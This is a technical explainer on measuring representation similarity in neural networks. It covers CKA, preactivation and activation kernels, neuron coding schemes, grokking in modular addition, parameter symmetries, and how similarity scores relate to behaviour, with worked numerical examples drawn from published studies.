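Reinforcement learning seems to move the hidden states less than supervised training does. *PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) studied pretrained models that were "mid-trained" on about 27 billion tokens, emphasizing mathematics, code and science, and then trained with reinforcement learning. Mid-training changed over 90% of the weights, and its effect on CKA varied from model to model. Reinforcement learning changed about 5% of the weights and left CKA above 0.998 in all three models compared, on three kinds of text. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) likewise found that supervised fine-tuning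 moved representations further from the base model than reinforcement learning did. When reinforcement learning started from a fine-tuned model, the representations mostly stayed close to where fine-tuning had left them.

A model can change in important ways even when the CKA is 0.998. During reinforcement learning after mid-training, one of the model families gradually learned to solve problems it could not solve at first. Runwal and colleagues also averaged the states over all tokens of a text, which can hide changes at a few decisive tokens.

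Their result is also consistent with the fall in RankMe that Li's group measured. Suppose a layer has one direction with variance 100 and 1,000 weak directions with variance 0.1 each. RankMe is then 63. If training halves the variance of every weak direction, RankMe falls to 19, but the CKA between the two versions is 0.9999. The weak directions hold half of the original variance, but they contribute almost nothing to CKA because it squares the variances.

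Methods that identify individual features can detect such small differences. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) used crosscoders, which describe the states of two models with a shared list of features and give each feature a separate strength in each model. Most features were about equally strong in the base model and its post-trained version, whether the post-training was supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The two training methods differed in the rare features that belonged almost entirely to either the base or the post-trained model.

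How far a model moves from its base model during post-training may also be related to how much it forgets. *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) compared the final layer of many post-trained versions of Llama-3-8B with that of the base model. Versions that differed more from the base model tended to fit their new training text better but predict held-out text worse. Both correlations were modest, at 0.38 and 0.35 in absolute value.

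## Can two layers have the same covariance and represent different things?

Yes. Rotating a layer's preactivations leaves H unchanged but can change the activations, and with them what the next layer receives.

The patterns u₁ = (1, 1, −1, −1) and u₂ = (1, −1, 1, −1) from the earlier examples are enough to show what can be lost. Let one layer have two neurons with these preactivations on four inputs. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives a second layer, with the patterns (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and (u₁ − u₂)/√2:

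| Input | Original layer | After ReLU | Rotated layer | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (√2, 0) | (√2, 0) |
| 2 | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, √2) | (0, √2) |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, −√2) | (0, 0) |
| 4 | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (−√2, 0) | (0, 0) |

H is identical in both layers, so linear CKA and the Procrustes cosine are both 1. After ReLU, the original layer gives inputs 3 and 4 different activations, while the rotated layer maps both to zero, so every later layer of the second network computes the same output for both inputs. The CKA between the two layers' activations is 0.63.

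### When H determines the next layer

If the preactivations follow a Gaussian distribution across neurons with mean zero, H determines the activation kernel Φ, as in the recursion for untrained networks. Rotation then leaves Φ unchanged, because independent Gaussian neurons remain independent and Gaussian, with the same covariance, when rotated.

Even wide layers with the same H can have different distances between inputs after ReLU. For example, we can copy each neuron of the original and rotated layers 250 times, then make a third layer by drawing 500 neurons with the pattern (g₁u₁ + g₂u₂)/√2, where g₁ and g₂ are independent standard normal numbers. All three layers have the same H, apart from sampling noise in the third. After ReLU, the squared distance between inputs 3 and 4, divided by the width, is 0.5 in the first layer, 0 in the second and about 0.68 in the third.

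Feature learning can make a layer non-Gaussian in this way. In the Bayesian theory of van Meegen and Sompolinsky, training multiplies the Gaussian probability of a last-layer neuron's preactivations z by

exp(a tᵀφ(z)),

where a is the neuron's readout weight and t lists the remaining training errors, divided by the noise level. In a linear network φ(z) = z, and the product is another Gaussian with a shifted mean. With any other nonlinearity the product is generally not Gaussian, and H no longer determines Φ.

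### Three ways to code the same classes

Like H, Φ can be identical in two layers whose individual neurons respond differently. Suppose each layer has 500 neurons and represents two classes. In one layer, 250 neurons have activation 1 on the first class and 0 on the second, and the other 250 do the reverse. In the other layer, one neuron has activation √250, or about 15.8, on the first class and 0 on the second, another neuron does the reverse, and the remaining 498 have activation 0 on both. Φ is 0.5 within a class and 0 between classes in both layers.

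Van Meegen and Sompolinsky found both arrangements in trained networks. They call the set of classes that activate a neuron its code, and the collection of codes in a layer its coding scheme. Their toy task has mutually orthogonal inputs with randomly assigned classes. For two classes, they sampled networks trained on 500 inputs, each with one hidden layer of 500 linear, sigmoidal or ReLU neurons. The activation kernels were similar for all three neuron types, but the coding schemes differed. They then used three classes, with half the inputs in class 0 and a quarter in each of the other two.

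**Linear networks have an analog code.** Every neuron responds to all the classes, with strengths set by its readout weights. These weights follow a Gaussian distribution across neurons, so the responses vary in strength but no group of neurons stands out.

**Sigmoidal networks have a redundant code.** Their nonlinearity rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Each neuron's readout weights take one of a few possible sets of values, and large groups of neurons share the same set and the same code. With target outputs of 1 for the correct class and 0.5 for the others, the layer had four codes. These were 1-1-0, 1-0-1, 0-1-1 and, in a small fraction of neurons, 1-1-1, where 1 marks a class that activates the neuron. Three codes would have been enough for the task, and the theory also has solutions with only three, but they are less probable.

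The codes depend on details that the class labels do not determine. When van Meegen and Sompolinsky changed the target for the wrong classes, and nothing else, the scheme changed:

| Target for the wrong classes | Codes in the layer |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1-0-0, 0-1-0, 0-0-1, 1-1-0, 1-0-1, 0-1-1 |
| 0.3 | 1-0-0, 1-1-0, 1-0-1, 0-1-1 |
| 0.4 | 1-1-0, 1-0-1, 0-1-1 |
| 0.5 | 1-1-0, 1-0-1, 0-1-1, 1-1-1 |

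The coding scheme also depends on the noise level (temperature). At 0.08, the layer with targets of 1 and 0.5 had no code. At 0.07 a subset of neurons had one, and by 0.01 the scheme was the same as at 0.0001, the level used elsewhere.

**ReLU networks have a sparse code.** Three of the 500 neurons each responded strongly to one class. These outliers have activations and readout weights of order √N, so each adds an amount of order 1 to the output even though the readout divides by N. The other neurons all follow one distribution and hardly distinguish the classes.

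The sizes of the weights partly explain the difference between the last two schemes. A sigmoidal activation cannot exceed 1, so a lone neuron would need a readout weight of order N to produce an output of order 1. That weight squared is of order N², whereas the squared weights of N neurons with weights of order 1 add up to order N. A preference for small weights therefore spreads the task over many neurons. A lone ReLU neuron can produce the same output with an activation and a readout weight each of order √N, so its squared weights add up to order N, as in the spread-out solution. Concentrating the task in a few ReLU neurons therefore does not increase the sum of squared weights to leading order, though this argument does not show why the concentrated solution is more probable.

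The difference would matter to anyone who edits or prunes the network. Deleting three random neurons from the redundant layer would change little, but deleting the three outliers from the sparse layer would remove nearly everything its output depends on. Comparing the kernels would not reveal this difference, because they are similar.

#### Digits and photographs

Van Meegen and Sompolinsky found the same schemes when they repeated their experiment on the digits 0, 1 and 2 with nonlinear networks. The sigmoidal network had a redundant code, and the ReLU network had three outliers, one for each digit. Both codes carried over to 100 test images, though the sigmoidal network's deviated on some of them. Errors on 1,000 test images were lower than those of the corresponding fixed-kernel predictor. Most of the improvement came from smaller variation between sampled networks, while the average prediction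 improved only slightly or not at all.

When trained on 100 greyscale photographs from three CIFAR-10 classes, the sigmoidal network formed the same kind of code on its training images, but on test images the code disappeared and the predictions were almost random. A clear code on training data, like high label alignment, therefore does not show that the features are useful. A larger sigmoidal network, with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and all 50,000 training images in ten classes, reached 45% accuracy, and its codes carried over to test images to varying degrees. Lee's group reached 55.7% on CIFAR-10 with a fixed kernel, so a visible code does not imply good performance either.

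#### Broken permutation symmetry

Every solution has many equally probable copies that differ only in how the neurons are numbered. In the linear network, sampling moves freely between these copies, so a neuron that responds strongly to class 0 at one moment can respond weakly to it later.

In the last layer of the sigmoidal and ReLU networks, regions of very low probability separate the copies, so a neuron with the code 1-1-0 keeps it throughout sampling. Physicists call this spontaneous symmetry breaking, because the rules treat all neurons alike but any one solution does not. In a sigmoidal network with two hidden layers, only the last layer's codes were frozen. First-layer neurons kept switching codes, but after the neurons were reordered, the layer looked the same at the end of sampling as at the start. In the corresponding ReLU network, the codes were frozen in both layers.

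Reordering the neurons preserves these coding schemes, but rotation does not. Rotating a sparse layer would spread the three outliers over all 500 neurons and hide the structure, while leaving the kernel unchanged. Comparisons of coding schemes should therefore align two layers only by reordering their neurons. For the two-neuron layers at the start of this section, the best reordering gives a cosine of 0.71 between the preactivations, compared with 1 for the best rotation.

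It is uncertain how common such clean schemes are in networks trained in the usual way. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky sampled for a long time with added noise and made the weight decay on the readout stronger for larger training sets, which they believe is uncommon in practice. They suspect the weight decay is crucial, and found the noise less important. Without noise, sigmoidal networks still reached the same scheme, apart from a few neurons in some runs, and ReLU networks reached a less sparse one. In both kinds of network, a code appeared while the training error was still falling, and weight decay sharpened it long after the error had levelled off.

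### What a linear readout can use

If the hidden layers stay fixed and only a linear readout is trained, its predictions depend on the layer only through the kernel. Bordelon and Pehlevan derive this in *Population codes enable learning from few examples by shaping inductive bias* for a readout neuron that receives the responses of many sensory neurons. The readout starts with zero weights, and each update adds a multiple of the response to a training example. The final weights are therefore a weighted sum of those responses, and the individual responses affect the predictions only through the kernel. The predictions follow the formula that Lee's group used for fixed kernels, without the noise term.

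In the two-neuron example, a linear readout trained on the preactivations to output 1 on input 3 and −1 on input 4 has weights (0, 1) for the original layer and (1/√2, −1/√2) for the rotated one. Both readouts then predict 1 for input 1 and −1 for input 2. The predictions of a linear probe on preactivations depend on the layer only through H. The network's own readout receives activations, so its relevant kernel is Φ, which differs between the two layers.

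Bordelon and Pehlevan demonstrated the result on recordings of about 20,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex of a mouse viewing striped gratings at different angles. They randomly rotated the recorded responses, which completely changed the response curves of individual neurons. Readouts from the original and rotated responses still made the same predictions and had the same error at every training set size.

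A readout learns the patterns with the largest eigenvalues fastest during training, and it also needs the fewest examples to learn them. In the mouse recordings, the largest eigenvalues belonged to functions that vary slowly with the angle of the grating, so a readout needed fewer examples to divide the angles into a few broad ranges than into many narrow ones. On images of birds and mice, the strongest directions of the responses did not separate the two categories, and linear readouts performed poorly.

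Even in this setting, layers with the same kernel can differ in total activity, because the kernel fixes the sum of the squared responses to an input but not the sum of the responses. In the 500-neuron example, the activations on one input add up to 250 in the redundant layer and 15.8 in the sparse one. Bordelon and Pehlevan found that the mouse's neurons had lower total activity than other sets of responses with the same kernel, which would save energy.

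The equivalence also depends on how the readout learns. It holds with ordinary weight decay, because a rotation preserves the sum of squared weights, but it would fail with a penalty on the sum of absolute weights, which a rotation changes. When the hidden layers learn too, the change in a wide network's output depends on kernels of gradients as well as the kernel of the responses, according to *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior*.

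### The distribution over single neurons

H does not capture how patterns are distributed across neurons. Each neuron assigns a preactivation to every input, which defines a function z(x). A layer is a collection of N such functions, and because the numbering of the neurons is arbitrary, it is fully described by how often each function occurs. H is the average of z(x)z(x′) over this distribution, and Φ is another average over the same distribution.

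Each neuron in the three wide layers from the start of this section has two coordinates, its amounts of u₁ and u₂. In the first layer, half the neurons lie at (1, 0) and half at (0, 1). In the second, half lie at (0.71, 0.71) and half at (0.71, −0.71). In the third, they form a round cloud. The average square of the first coordinate is 0.5 in all three layers, but its average fourth power is 0.5, 0.25 and 0.75 respectively.

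Mean-field theory makes it tractable to estimate a distribution over functions for wide networks, by treating each neuron as responding to the combined output of all the others. One neuron out of thousands hardly affects that output, so the neurons become independent of each other once the output is known. As in the kernel equations for feature learning, the solution has to be self-consistent, meaning that the neurons' contributions must add up to the output that was assumed.

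In *Mean field sequence*, Dmitry and Lauren tested the idea on a network with two inputs, so each neuron's incoming weights are a point in the plane. After training, the points formed a clover leaf instead of a round Gaussian cloud. They then trained 2,048 neurons separately, each against the fixed output of the trained network. Together these neurons formed the same clover leaf and had a similar error. When the fixed output came from a network closer to the lazy regime, the separately trained neurons did not match that network's distribution.

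### Modular addition

When a network learns modular addition, the distribution can reveal a lot even if H shows nothing. The task is to compute n + m modulo a prime p: add two numbers from 0 to p − 1, and subtract p if the result is p or more. Small networks often fit their training examples long before they suddenly succeed on new ones, a delay known as grokking. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) cites several accounts that explain grokking as a late move from lazy to feature learning. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) give one of these accounts, a mean-field theory of single neurons, in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*.

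The network has one hidden layer, a squaring nonlinearity and p outputs, one for each possible answer. Each neuron has a weight wₙ for each value n of the first number and a weight vₘ for each value m of the second, so its preactivation on the pair (n, m) is wₙ + vₘ.

#### Why H misses the solution

Before feature learning, the weights are independent Gaussians with variance 1. An entry of H is then 2 for a pair with itself, 1 for two different pairs with the same first or second number, and 0 for all others. Because the activation is squared, the corresponding entries of Φ are 12, 6 and 4. Neither kernel makes pairs with the same sum more alike than other pairs. Rubin and colleagues show that Φ gives the same eigenvalue to all (p − 1)² independent functions that depend jointly on both numbers. Only p − 1 of these are functions of the sum. Since their eigenvalue is no larger than that of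 the rest, the network needs on the order of p² examples, practically the whole addition table, so it can do little more than memorize.

Now suppose instead that each neuron uses a single frequency k:

z(n, m) = A[cos(2πkn/p + α) + cos(2πkm/p + β)].

The frequencies from 1 to p − 1 are equally common, and the phases α and β are random. Squaring this preactivation produces, among other terms,

A² cos(2πk(n + m)/p + α + β),

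which depends only on the sum. If the readout weight for answer q is proportional to cos(2πkq/p + α + β), averaging over the random phases cancels all the other terms and leaves a multiple of cos(2πk(n + m − q)/p). Adding up all the frequencies gives p − 1 when q is the correct answer and −1 otherwise, which is the target up to a constant factor. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) found that trained two-layer networks solve the task in a related way, which it describes as majority voting in the Fourier domain.

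A comparison of H before and after learning this solution would find no change. Averaged over frequencies, the cosine of 2πk(n − n′)/p is 1 if n = n′ and −1/(p − 1) otherwise, so H again depends only on how many numbers two pairs have in common. After centring, it is an exact multiple of the H of the Gaussian network. For very wide layers and p = 401, the scores are:

| Measure (centred) | Preactivations | Activations |
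|---|---|---|
| CKA between the Gaussian and single-frequency layers | 1 | 0.25 |
| Label alignment, Gaussian layer | 0 | 0.0035 |
| Label alignment, single-frequency layer | 0 | 0.69 |

The label alignment of H would stay at zero for any weights, because a function of n plus a function of m is uncorrelated with every centred function of n + m. The change is visible in the weights of individual neurons, because a Gaussian neuron has some of every frequency and the other kind has only one. The exact match in H depends on all frequencies being equally common, so a network that used only a few would have a different H.

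#### The transition

In the theory of Rubin and colleagues, cosines appear because the task treats all shifts of n and m alike. Let R be the squared strength of frequency k in a neuron's weights, which turns out to be the same for both numbers at the most probable values. The negative logarithm of its probability is proportional to

p(R − ua²R² + γR³/3), with u = 2σ_a²p²/(Nσ⁴).

The first term comes from ordinary weight decay. The second rewards frequencies that reduce the error, and a is the fraction of the target that the network has not yet learned. The third is an extra penalty, with strength γ, that keeps the weights finite. In u, N is the width, σ² is the noise, and σ_a² is the scale of the readout weights.

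When u is small, the expression is lowest at R = 0, which is the Gaussian phase. As u grows, a second minimum appears, and it becomes as low as the first when ua² = 2√(γ/3). This second minimum is then at R = √(3/γ), so a neuron's weights jump instead of changing gradually. This is a first-order phase transition, like the condensation of water vapour. As some neurons jump, the error a falls, which makes the jump less favourable for the rest. Neurons that have jumped therefore coexist with neurons that haven't over a range of noise levels.

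For p = 401 and 1,000 neurons, Rubin and colleagues calculated that this mixed phase begins when the noise σ² falls to about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175. The remaining error drops by about 30% over this range.

For modular addition, Rubin's group solved the equations but trained no networks, and compared the solution with cosine weights from an earlier study by Andrey Gromov. The calculation uses all p² pairs, so no unseen pairs are left to measure generalization, and the noise drives the transition. The paper therefore doesn't fully support Dmitry and Lauren, who describe the work as a complete account of modular addition, verified experimentally to very high precision, and say it also predicts the fraction of the data at which the transition happens.

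The extra penalty also matters, because it acts on each frequency separately. The frequencies therefore switch on independently, and below a noise of 0.175 every neuron carries all of them. Φ then favours functions of the sum no more than it did before the transition, according to the paper's formula for the kernel. The calculation yields the cosines and the jump, but not the single-frequency neurons of the example above. Rubin's group reports qualitatively similar results for a more natural penalty, using a further approximation.

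#### The same transition in trained networks

The paper's experiments use a different task, whose target is a linear function of one hidden direction in a 150-dimensional input plus a small cubic correction. Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks with 700 neurons each on 3,000 examples and measured how strongly each neuron's weights pointed along the hidden direction. At high noise, the values formed a single peak around zero. Below a noise of about 0.18, some neurons' values clustered near +1 and −1, and the networks began to learn the cubic part, which a fixed kernel would have needed about 500,000 examples to learn. The measured distributions moved closer to the theory's predictions as the group increased the width, input dimension and amount of data together.

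A further experiment with only 600 examples connects the transition to grokking. Narrowing the network from 2,800 to 700 neurons produced the same side peaks. In the narrowest networks, the test error stayed high long after the training error had fallen, then dropped sharply.

Rubin and colleagues suggest using such peaks to detect when a model is close to grokking. One would compute each neuron's component along the leading eigenvectors of a layer's kernel and look for neurons whose components don't fit a Gaussian. The search has to include rare, extreme values, because only three neurons in 500 represented the classes in the sparse ReLU networks.

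## Can networks that compute the same function have different covariances?

Yes, because copying neurons can change the covariance without changing the function. Suppose a network's hidden layer has two neurons, with preactivations u₁ = (1, 1, −1, −1) and u₂ = (1, −1, 1, −1) on four inputs. We get network A by replacing the first neuron with ten copies, each with the same incoming weights and a tenth of the outgoing weight. We get network B by doing the same to the second neuron instead. The ten copies together contribute exactly what the single neuron did, so A and B give the same output on every possible input, not just these four.

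Both layers have 11 neurons, and their preactivation kernels are

H(A) = (10u₁u₁ᵀ + u₂u₂ᵀ)/11 and H(B) = (u₁u₁ᵀ + 10u₂u₂ᵀ)/11,

with u₁ and u₂ written as columns. Their linear CKA is (10 + 10)/(100 + 1) = 0.20. With M copies it is 2M/(M² + 1), which tends to 0 as M grows:

| Copies | Linear CKA | Procrustes cosine | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 1 |
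| 100 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 1 |

Canonical correlations are unaffected by the copies because a weighted sum of neurons can always compensate for them. The difference between A and B remains after ReLU. ReLU turns u₁ into (1, 1, 0, 0), which becomes u₁/2 after centring, and u₂ likewise becomes u₂/2, so the CKA between the activations is also 0.20.

The converse is simpler. Two networks with the same hidden weights and different readouts have identical kernels and compute different functions.

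### Adding, copying and rescaling neurons

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, catalogue the ways to change the weights of a network with one hidden layer without changing its function. They prove that all the changes in their catalogue act on the activations by adding, copying or rescaling neurons, or by undoing these steps.

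Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number doesn't change the function a ReLU network computes. Multiplying by √10 changes the shape of H exactly as ten copies of the neuron do. Adding a neuron whose outgoing weights are zero also leaves the function unchanged. If such a neuron has preactivations 10u₃, where u₃ = (1, −1, −1, 1), adding it to the original two-neuron layer gives a CKA of 0.014 between the old and new layers. Adding it to two layers, one with only u₁ and the other with only u₂, raises their CKA from 0 to 0.9999.

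Theiss and colleagues showed this on XOR, the task of reporting whether exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Gradient descent produced six ReLU networks with two hidden neurons each. The networks fell into two families that gave the same four answers but computed different functions of continuous inputs. The families' activation kernels were nearly uncorrelated. The researchers added a neuron with no outgoing weight to a network from one family, copied that neuron and rescaled the copies, which moved the network's kernel close to that of the other family.

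In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, Armenta (2026) rescaled individual neurons of pretrained image networks to produce pairs that computed exactly the same function. None of the eight commonly used similarity scores tested gave these pairs the value for a perfect match. Plain CCA would have, because it is unaffected by invertible linear maps. Armenta concludes that hidden activations are a property of a network with a particular choice of weights, not of the function it computes, and proposes a gradient-based measure that depends only on the function near each input.

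### Which solutions have a unique kernel?

These constructions show what is possible, but training may favour some versions of a function over others. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked this out for linear networks with one hidden layer, whose output is W₂W₁x. In such a network, the readout can undo any invertible linear map of the hidden layer. They divided the solutions that fit the training data as well as possible by what else the weights minimize:

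| Further quantity minimized | Kernel of the hidden layer |
|---|---|
| None | almost arbitrary |
| Size of the whole map, ‖W₂W₁‖² | almost arbitrary |
| Hidden responses plus readout, ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | unique |
| All weights, ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | unique |

The columns of X are the training inputs. To show how freely hidden responses can vary in the first two groups, Braun and colleagues chose weights that perfectly solved a task in which items belong to a hierarchy of categories, while arranging the items' hidden responses in the shape of an elephant.

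In the last two groups, the training data determine the kernel, and only a rotation or reflection of the hidden layer remains free. For orthogonal inputs of length 1 and a single output, both kernels are yyᵀ/‖y‖, apart from the factor 1/N, which is the pattern that feature learning adds to H in linear networks. For correlated inputs, minimizing the hidden responses gives a kernel that reflects the labels, while minimizing the weights gives one that mixes label and input structure. Their RSA similarity is therefore imperfect even when both networks compute the same function.

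Resistance to noise in the weights, but not in the inputs, can explain why a network ends up in one group or another. Input noise passes through the product W₂W₁, so networks that compute the same function resist it equally well, even if their kernels differ. An error in W₂ multiplies the hidden responses and an error in W₁ is multiplied by W₂, so large responses and large readout weights both increase the effect of weight noise on the output. The solutions that best resist weight noise minimize ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², up to constants that depend on the noise levels.

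Braun and colleagues prove that reaching the lowest possible error on a second dataset, while still solving the first, constrains only the product W₂W₁. Good performance on new data therefore does not determine the kernel either.

They found similar freedom in a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons trained on handwritten digits. They reshaped its activations on 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing its predicted class for any training image. In a separate test, they compared the original network with networks that had rescaled, copied or unused neurons but computed exactly the same function. With noise added to the weights, these networks lost accuracy faster than the original, though copying neurons did less harm because the copies' errors partly averaged out.

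Weight decay can remove the ambiguity in the same way. Suppose a ReLU neuron has an incoming weight vector of length w and a single outgoing weight of size a. Multiplying the incoming weights by α and dividing the outgoing weight by α gives a penalty of α²w² + a²/α², which is lowest when α² = a/w. For M copies with outgoing weights a/M, the best α² is a/(Mw). The copies then contribute M × a/(Mw) = a/w times the original pattern to the kernel, whatever M is. After this adjustment, networks A and B have a CKA of 1 again, although both keep all their copies. Theiss and colleagues establish general conditions under which minimizing such norms gives a unique activation kernel, in which neurons count according to their contribution to the function.

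### When a hard task forces neurons to match

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) proves a positive result that does not rely on small weights. The idea is that a harder task has fewer solutions, so two networks that solve it without waste should resemble each other.

They begin with two networks whose preactivations are related, in two successive layers, by a linear map plus a constant that loses no information. A ReLU neuron counts as used if its preactivation crosses zero on the task's inputs and it has a nonzero outgoing weight. Such a neuron puts a bend in the next layer's preactivations at the inputs where it crosses zero. A linear map can't remove the bend, so the second network must have a neuron that crosses zero at the same inputs. It follows that, after the linear map, every used neuron of the first network matches a neuron of the second, up to scale. The matched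 share of the first network's layer is at least

m/d,

where d is the layer's width and m is the smallest number of used neurons with which any network of that design can reach the same error. The number m serves as a measure of how hard the task is for that layer. If a layer has 400 neurons and the task needs at least 300, at least three quarters of them must match.

A second theorem requires agreement at only one layer instead of two successive layers. If two networks agree up to a linear map at the last layer, and no layer has redundant neurons, then the neurons of all the earlier layers match too. There are exceptions, but the probability that randomly chosen weights give one is zero.

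Yamins and Nayebi connect this to an earlier experiment on image networks that were similar to the convolutional network AlexNet and started from different random weights. In each layer, a linear map matched the preactivations of two networks much more closely than it matched their activations. The nonlinearity made the networks less similar, and the next layer's weights made them more similar again. Comparing only activations would not have shown how closely the networks agreed.

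None of this guarantees a high CKA. The theorems concern which distinct neurons a network has, not how many copies there are of each, so networks A and B match perfectly while their CKA is 0.20. Yamins and Nayebi prove the same for RSA by copying a neuron in only one of two networks. With u₁ and u₂, this copying would make the CKA tend to 0.71 instead of 0. They propose corrected kernels, the simplest of which scales each distinct neuron's pattern to length 1 and counts it once. This raises the score between A and B to 1. Their broader conclusion, that hard tasks make the choice of score less important, therefore applies to CKA only after such a correction.

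The number of neurons that real networks need, m, is still uncertain. Yamins and Nayebi have not measured it, but they suspect that it is often a sizeable share of the width, since larger models keep improving. Training could also favour the exceptional weights, although they see no reason to expect this. For networks that agree only approximately, the theorems give bounds, but Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated the constants in them.

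### The same average prediction from different kernels

Feature learning itself can change a kernel without changing the function that a network computes on average. In a linear network trained in the Bayesian way, van Meegen and Sompolinsky found the same average prediction in the lazy and feature-learning regimes. If h₀(x) lists the inner products between a new input x and the training inputs, divided by the input dimension, the prediction is

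f(x) = YᵀH₀⁻¹h₀(x).

The formula for the learned kernel explains why. In the last hidden layer, H = H₀ + YU⁻¹Yᵀ on the training inputs, and the kernel values between x and those inputs are

h(x) = h₀(x) + YU⁻¹f(x) = (H₀ + YU⁻¹Yᵀ)H₀⁻¹h₀(x) = HH₀⁻¹h₀(x).

Multiplying by H⁻¹ gives H⁻¹h(x) = H₀⁻¹h₀(x). These are the weights a kernel method places on the training labels, so the old and new kernels give the same prediction. In the earlier example with 100 orthogonal inputs, the cosine between the two kernels was only 0.20.

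On the digits 0, 1 and 2, the feature-learning network still had a lower test error than the infinitely wide lazy one. The expected squared error is the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance of the predictions between sampled networks. The whole gain came from a reduction in this variance, which is negligible for large networks in the feature-learning regime. Averaging the outputs of many lazy networks would remove the same variance without changing their kernels.

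### Changing CKA in a trained network

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied what happens when some of the inputs move together in a layer. Suppose a fraction ρ of the inputs stays in place while all the others shift by the same distance in the same direction. As the distance grows, the linear CKA between the original and shifted layers tends to

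(ρ/(1 − ρ)) × (‖m‖²/V) × √γ,

where m is the mean response of the inputs that stayed, measured from the overall mean, V is the layer's total variance and γ is its participation ratio. The direction of the shift doesn't matter. If the next layer's weights are perpendicular to it, the shift has no effect on the network's output.

The formula also covers a single outlier, because moving one input away from the rest changes the centred kernel in the same way as moving the rest away from it. With 10,000 inputs, a participation ratio of 20 and an outlier that started at a typical distance from the mean, CKA tends to 0.0004 as the outlier moves farther away, even though all the other responses are identical in the two layers.

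Davari and colleagues tested this on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They took the last hidden layer's responses to 10,000 training images and moved some of those responses in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA fell to nearly 0, although the same linear classifier still classified both the original and the altered responses with over 90% accuracy. Moving the response to a single image also lowered CKA drastically, but that response had to be moved much farther.

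They then retrained the network to keep its outputs while changing the table of CKA scores between its layers. The original accuracy was 85.9%:

| Target for linear CKA | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First and last layers as similar as possible | 85.4% |
| All layers as similar as possible | 85.5% |
| All layers as dissimilar as possible | 85.4% |

They could even make the table look like a Christmas tree or a carrot while keeping accuracy about the same. In wide ResNet-34 networks, they replaced the table's blocks of near-identical layers with the pattern of a narrow network, and accuracy changed by at most 0.6 percentage points.

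When training required all layers to look alike under CKA, without specifying how, the network moved a group of images from one class far away from the others in the last hidden layer. This is the mechanism in the theorem, and it resembles the few dominant images that Nguyen's group found to be responsible for the blocks in ordinary networks. Still, most of these experiments were designed to change CKA, and Davari and colleagues accept that the problematic shifts may never occur in many applications. They advise particular caution with downloaded models whose training is unknown.

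### Regularizers and the neuron covariance

A regularizer is a change to training that is meant to improve performance on new data. Some regularizers directly penalize correlation between neurons, on the assumption that less correlated neurons generalize better. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018) questioned this assumption in *On the Statistical and Information-Theoretic Characteristics of Deep Network Representations*.

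Choi and colleagues prove that a linear layer can take on any neuron covariance of the same rank, with an adjustment to the next layer that keeps the network's output the same. A network with strongly correlated neurons in a linear layer therefore has an exact equivalent in which that layer's neurons are uncorrelated. In a ReLU layer, the only invertible linear changes to the activations that preserve the output are reordering and rescaling neurons, which do not change their correlations. They also applied 100 random matrices, which did not preserve the output exactly, to a ReLU layer. They selected one that raised the average correlation to 0.80 while the network, after some retraining of its output weights, performed about as well as before.

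Common regularizers changed the correlation between neurons in opposite directions. In the fifth layer of a network trained on handwritten digits, the average correlation, computed from positive activations only, was 0.25 without a regularizer. It rose to 0.70 with dropout, which sets the outputs of random neurons to zero during training, and fell to 0.19 with batch normalization, which standardizes each neuron's values over a batch of inputs. Choi and colleagues found that sparser activations did not consistently help or hurt when the rank of the covariance stayed the same. Lowering the rank did not help either, even for data generated from a few independent factors.

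The theorem shows that a good network can have almost any covariance in a linear layer. A penalty on correlation could still help training find a better function, as Choi's group acknowledges.

### Does similarity predict behaviour?

Networks trained in ordinary ways may resemble each other far more than the constructions require. van Rossem and Saxe (2024), in *When Representations Align*, explain why this could happen even across different designs. They treat a network as two flexible smooth functions, one from input to hidden layer and one from hidden layer to output, and follow two inputs whose hidden responses are close together. If training starts from small weights, the squared distance between the responses ends at

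c × (distance between the inputs) × (distance between their target outputs).

The network's design affects only the constant c, which CKA would ignore if c were the same for every pair. Minimizing the weights of a linear network gives the same product for a single pair. With large starting weights, the final distance also depends on the initial distance, so networks can end up with different distances. With two fitted constants, the theory matched the training of 20-layer networks on two inputs, across several designs and nonlinearities. It also described two digits within a larger dataset reasonably well.

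One direct test of a similarity score is whether, across many pairs of networks, those with more similar layers also behave more alike. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) varied properties such as depth and random starting weights, measured changes in behaviour such as the accuracy of a classifier trained on the layer, and computed the rank correlation between these changes and several scores. On two language tasks, CKA and the Procrustes distance tracked the changes better than projection-weighted CCA did. On image tasks, CKA and the Procrustes distance did about equally well. But the study also found that removing a layer's weak directions could lower accuracy considerably while barely changing CKA. According to *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, little research has compared similarity scores with behaviour, and in one such comparison no score was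 consistently best across the tests.

Model stitching tests function more directly by connecting the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, usually through a small trained link. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) altered images so that the first network represented them like the original test images, and found that CKA could differ substantially from the stitching result on these altered images.

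Yamins and Nayebi predict that, among networks that perform well, linear regression between layers should track behaviour better than uncorrected RSA or CKA. An earlier study found the opposite, which they attribute to its many poorly performing networks with random filters. They leave testing their prediction to future work.

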